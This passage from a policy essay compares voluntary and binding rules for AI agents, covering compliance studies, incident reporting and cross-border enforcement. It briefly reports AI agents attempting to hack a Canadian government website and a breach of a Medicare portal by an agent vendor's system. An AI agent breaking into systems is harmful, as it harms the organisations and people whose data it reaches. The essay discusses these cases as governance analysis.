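A law can still leave technical detail to standards. For example, it can require a deployer to keep adequate logs and let a standard that experts update every year set the format. The EU tried a version of this, and the delay to the AI Act shows the drawback, which is that companies can't use standards that don't exist yet. Duties that need little technical explanation, such as reporting serious incidents to a regulator, are easier to start early.

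Voluntary feedback also gives regulators a limited picture of how companies deploy agents. The companies that send IMDA feedback and agree to appear in its case studies are probably more careful than average, and few of them publish error rates. A company that gave its agent credentials for every system has little reason to volunteer. Regulators would learn more about such companies from mandatory incident reports, provided the companies comply.

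### The case for binding duties

Microsoft is one of the more surprising advocates of regulation, since it builds and sells AI. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) says companies and countries are in a race "without rules". It proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also says that every agent should have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires, and that controls outside the model should enforce these limits.

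Most of the proposals for agents resemble what IMDA already recommends. The disagreement is over whether a company should be free to skip them.

The main reason to remove that freedom is that the company often doesn't bear the cost of its agent's mistakes. Suppose a letting company uses an agent to screen tenants, and a $40,000 check each year would prevent 100 wrongful rejections that cost the applicants $1,500 each. Without the check, the applicants lose $150,000 while the company loses perhaps $10,000 from complaints. The company saves $30,000 by skipping the check, even though the check is worthwhile overall. Liability could correct this if the applicants sued, but many would never find out why the company had rejected them.

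Competition makes the problem worse. A careful company has to charge more or earn less than a rival that skips the check, and customers may not be able to tell the two apart. Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that large customers ask about safety and that a bad incident can ruin a company's reputation. This argument is more persuasive for a bank, whose customers can leave, than for a welfare office or a little-known company.

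Regulation can put smaller vendors at a disadvantage. If compliance costs every vendor $200,000, a company with 10,000 customers pays $20 per customer and a start-up with 100 customers pays $2,000. Microsoft can afford compliance staff more easily than most vendors, and it sells tools for managing identities and access, so it might benefit from the rules it proposes. It also wants governments to build on practices the industry has already developed. The proposals may still be sound, but a government should also ask smaller vendors and the people affected by agents what the rules should be.

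Australia's ministers make a more political argument for binding rules. Albanese said that public acceptance of AI, or its "social licence", was "absolutely critical", and the defence minister, Richard Marles, called for independent assessment of models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australia also wants to attract data centres, so its government evidently doesn't think binding rules will drive the industry away.

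### Do organisations follow voluntary rules?

There is little good evidence on how well organisations follow guidance for agents, partly because most of the guidance is less than a year old. Studies of earlier AI rules suggest that compliance varies a lot and that organisations overestimate how well they comply.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments, which began in 2023, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe, so the scores measure visible compliance, and outsiders have little other evidence when a commitment is voluntary.

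The gap also appears among ordinary businesses. The *Responsible AI Index 2024*, commissioned by Australia's National AI Centre, found that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29% of cases. A survey that only asks companies whether they follow a framework could therefore be very misleading.

Legal duties don't guarantee compliance either. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall within the law, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the others were exempt and which were ignoring it. The AI Act's exemption for low-risk systems could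 cause a similar problem, since companies make the first judgement about whether their own products qualify.

Voluntary guidance is best compared with a law as regulators would realistically enforce it. If a regulator has five inspectors for 20,000 deployers, a careless company may reasonably expect never to be inspected. A simple duty that outsiders can check, such as publishing the name of an accountable officer, needs fewer inspectors than a requirement for "appropriate" safeguards.

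Governments can also make guidance binding by contract. Without waiting for a new law, a welfare ministry could refuse to buy any agent whose vendor doesn't supply logs and report incidents within a day. This works only for vendors that want the ministry's business.

A government that prefers to wait could at least answer Lim's question about triggers. For example, it might announce that inspectors will visit 100 deployers of high-risk agents next year, and that it will propose a law if fewer than 80 can name an accountable person and produce usable logs. The exact numbers would be debatable, but companies would have a reason to comply early, and the government would learn how many already do.

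### When an agent acts across borders

An agent can reach a foreign computer as easily as a local one, so the rules in its own country may not be the only ones that apply. Suppose a recruitment company in Singapore uses an agent to rank candidates for a job in Paris. IMDA's framework is voluntary for the company. But the AI Act can apply to a deployer outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU, and ranking job candidates is on the Act's high-risk list. Once the high-risk duties begin, the company could be required to have a safeguard when it fills a job in France but not when it fills one in Singapore.

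Enforcement is harder than deciding which law applies. A French regulator can't easily inspect an office in Singapore or collect a fine from a company with no money in Europe. The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring foreign providers of high-risk systems, but not foreign deployers, to appoint a representative in the EU. Australia will have more leverage over OpenAI, which is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, than over a small developer with no Australian business.

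Some agents have no company behind them that a regulator could reach. In *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, Chee (2026) reports Teo's point that malicious users can download openly available models and run them on their own computers. A law on advanced models won't stop someone abroad who has already downloaded one, so every country also needs systems that can withstand a hostile agent.

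In October an MP, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers have to notify Singapore's authorities promptly about incidents. Tan Kiat How welcomed companies that take responsibility but said Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He is right that a victim shouldn't depend on the attacker's honesty. A duty to notify would still help in cases like the Medicare portal, where the developer knew about the breach weeks before the victim did. In another example, the research firm Transluce said at the end of September that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June.

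Cross-border investigations also need records from several countries. If the rent-support agent's vendor is in the US and its document reader runs in Japan, the welfare office may need logs from both countries to find out why a payslip was misread. The office can secure access to these logs through contracts with its suppliers, but if a stranger's agent breaks into its systems, it has no contract to rely on and may have to ask a foreign government for help.

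Companies sometimes deal with conflicting laws by following the strictest one everywhere, since maintaining one version of a product is cheaper than maintaining two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the strict law is European. This approach may work for a vendor's logging tools, but probably less well for an agent's permissions or human checks, which each deployer can set differently in each country.

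Governments have started to look for common rules. In September, Singapore joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for international cooperation and stronger safeguards for advanced models, according to Chee. Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027 and intends to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents in the region, AsiaOne reports. Officials from several governments have also formed a working group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), they acknowledge that their legal frameworks differ and say that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

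Governments may find it easier to agree on incident reporting than on how to regulate agents. Microsoft proposes that they name national contact points, set up secure channels and use the same basic fields in incident reports. Its proposal would make reports of defined critical incidents mandatory but protect companies that share near misses, since fear of punishment could discourage them from sharing. A country with voluntary rules for deployers could join such a system as easily as one with binding rules. If the system had existed in August, OpenAI would have known where to report the Medicare breach, but someone would still have had to make the company report it promptly.
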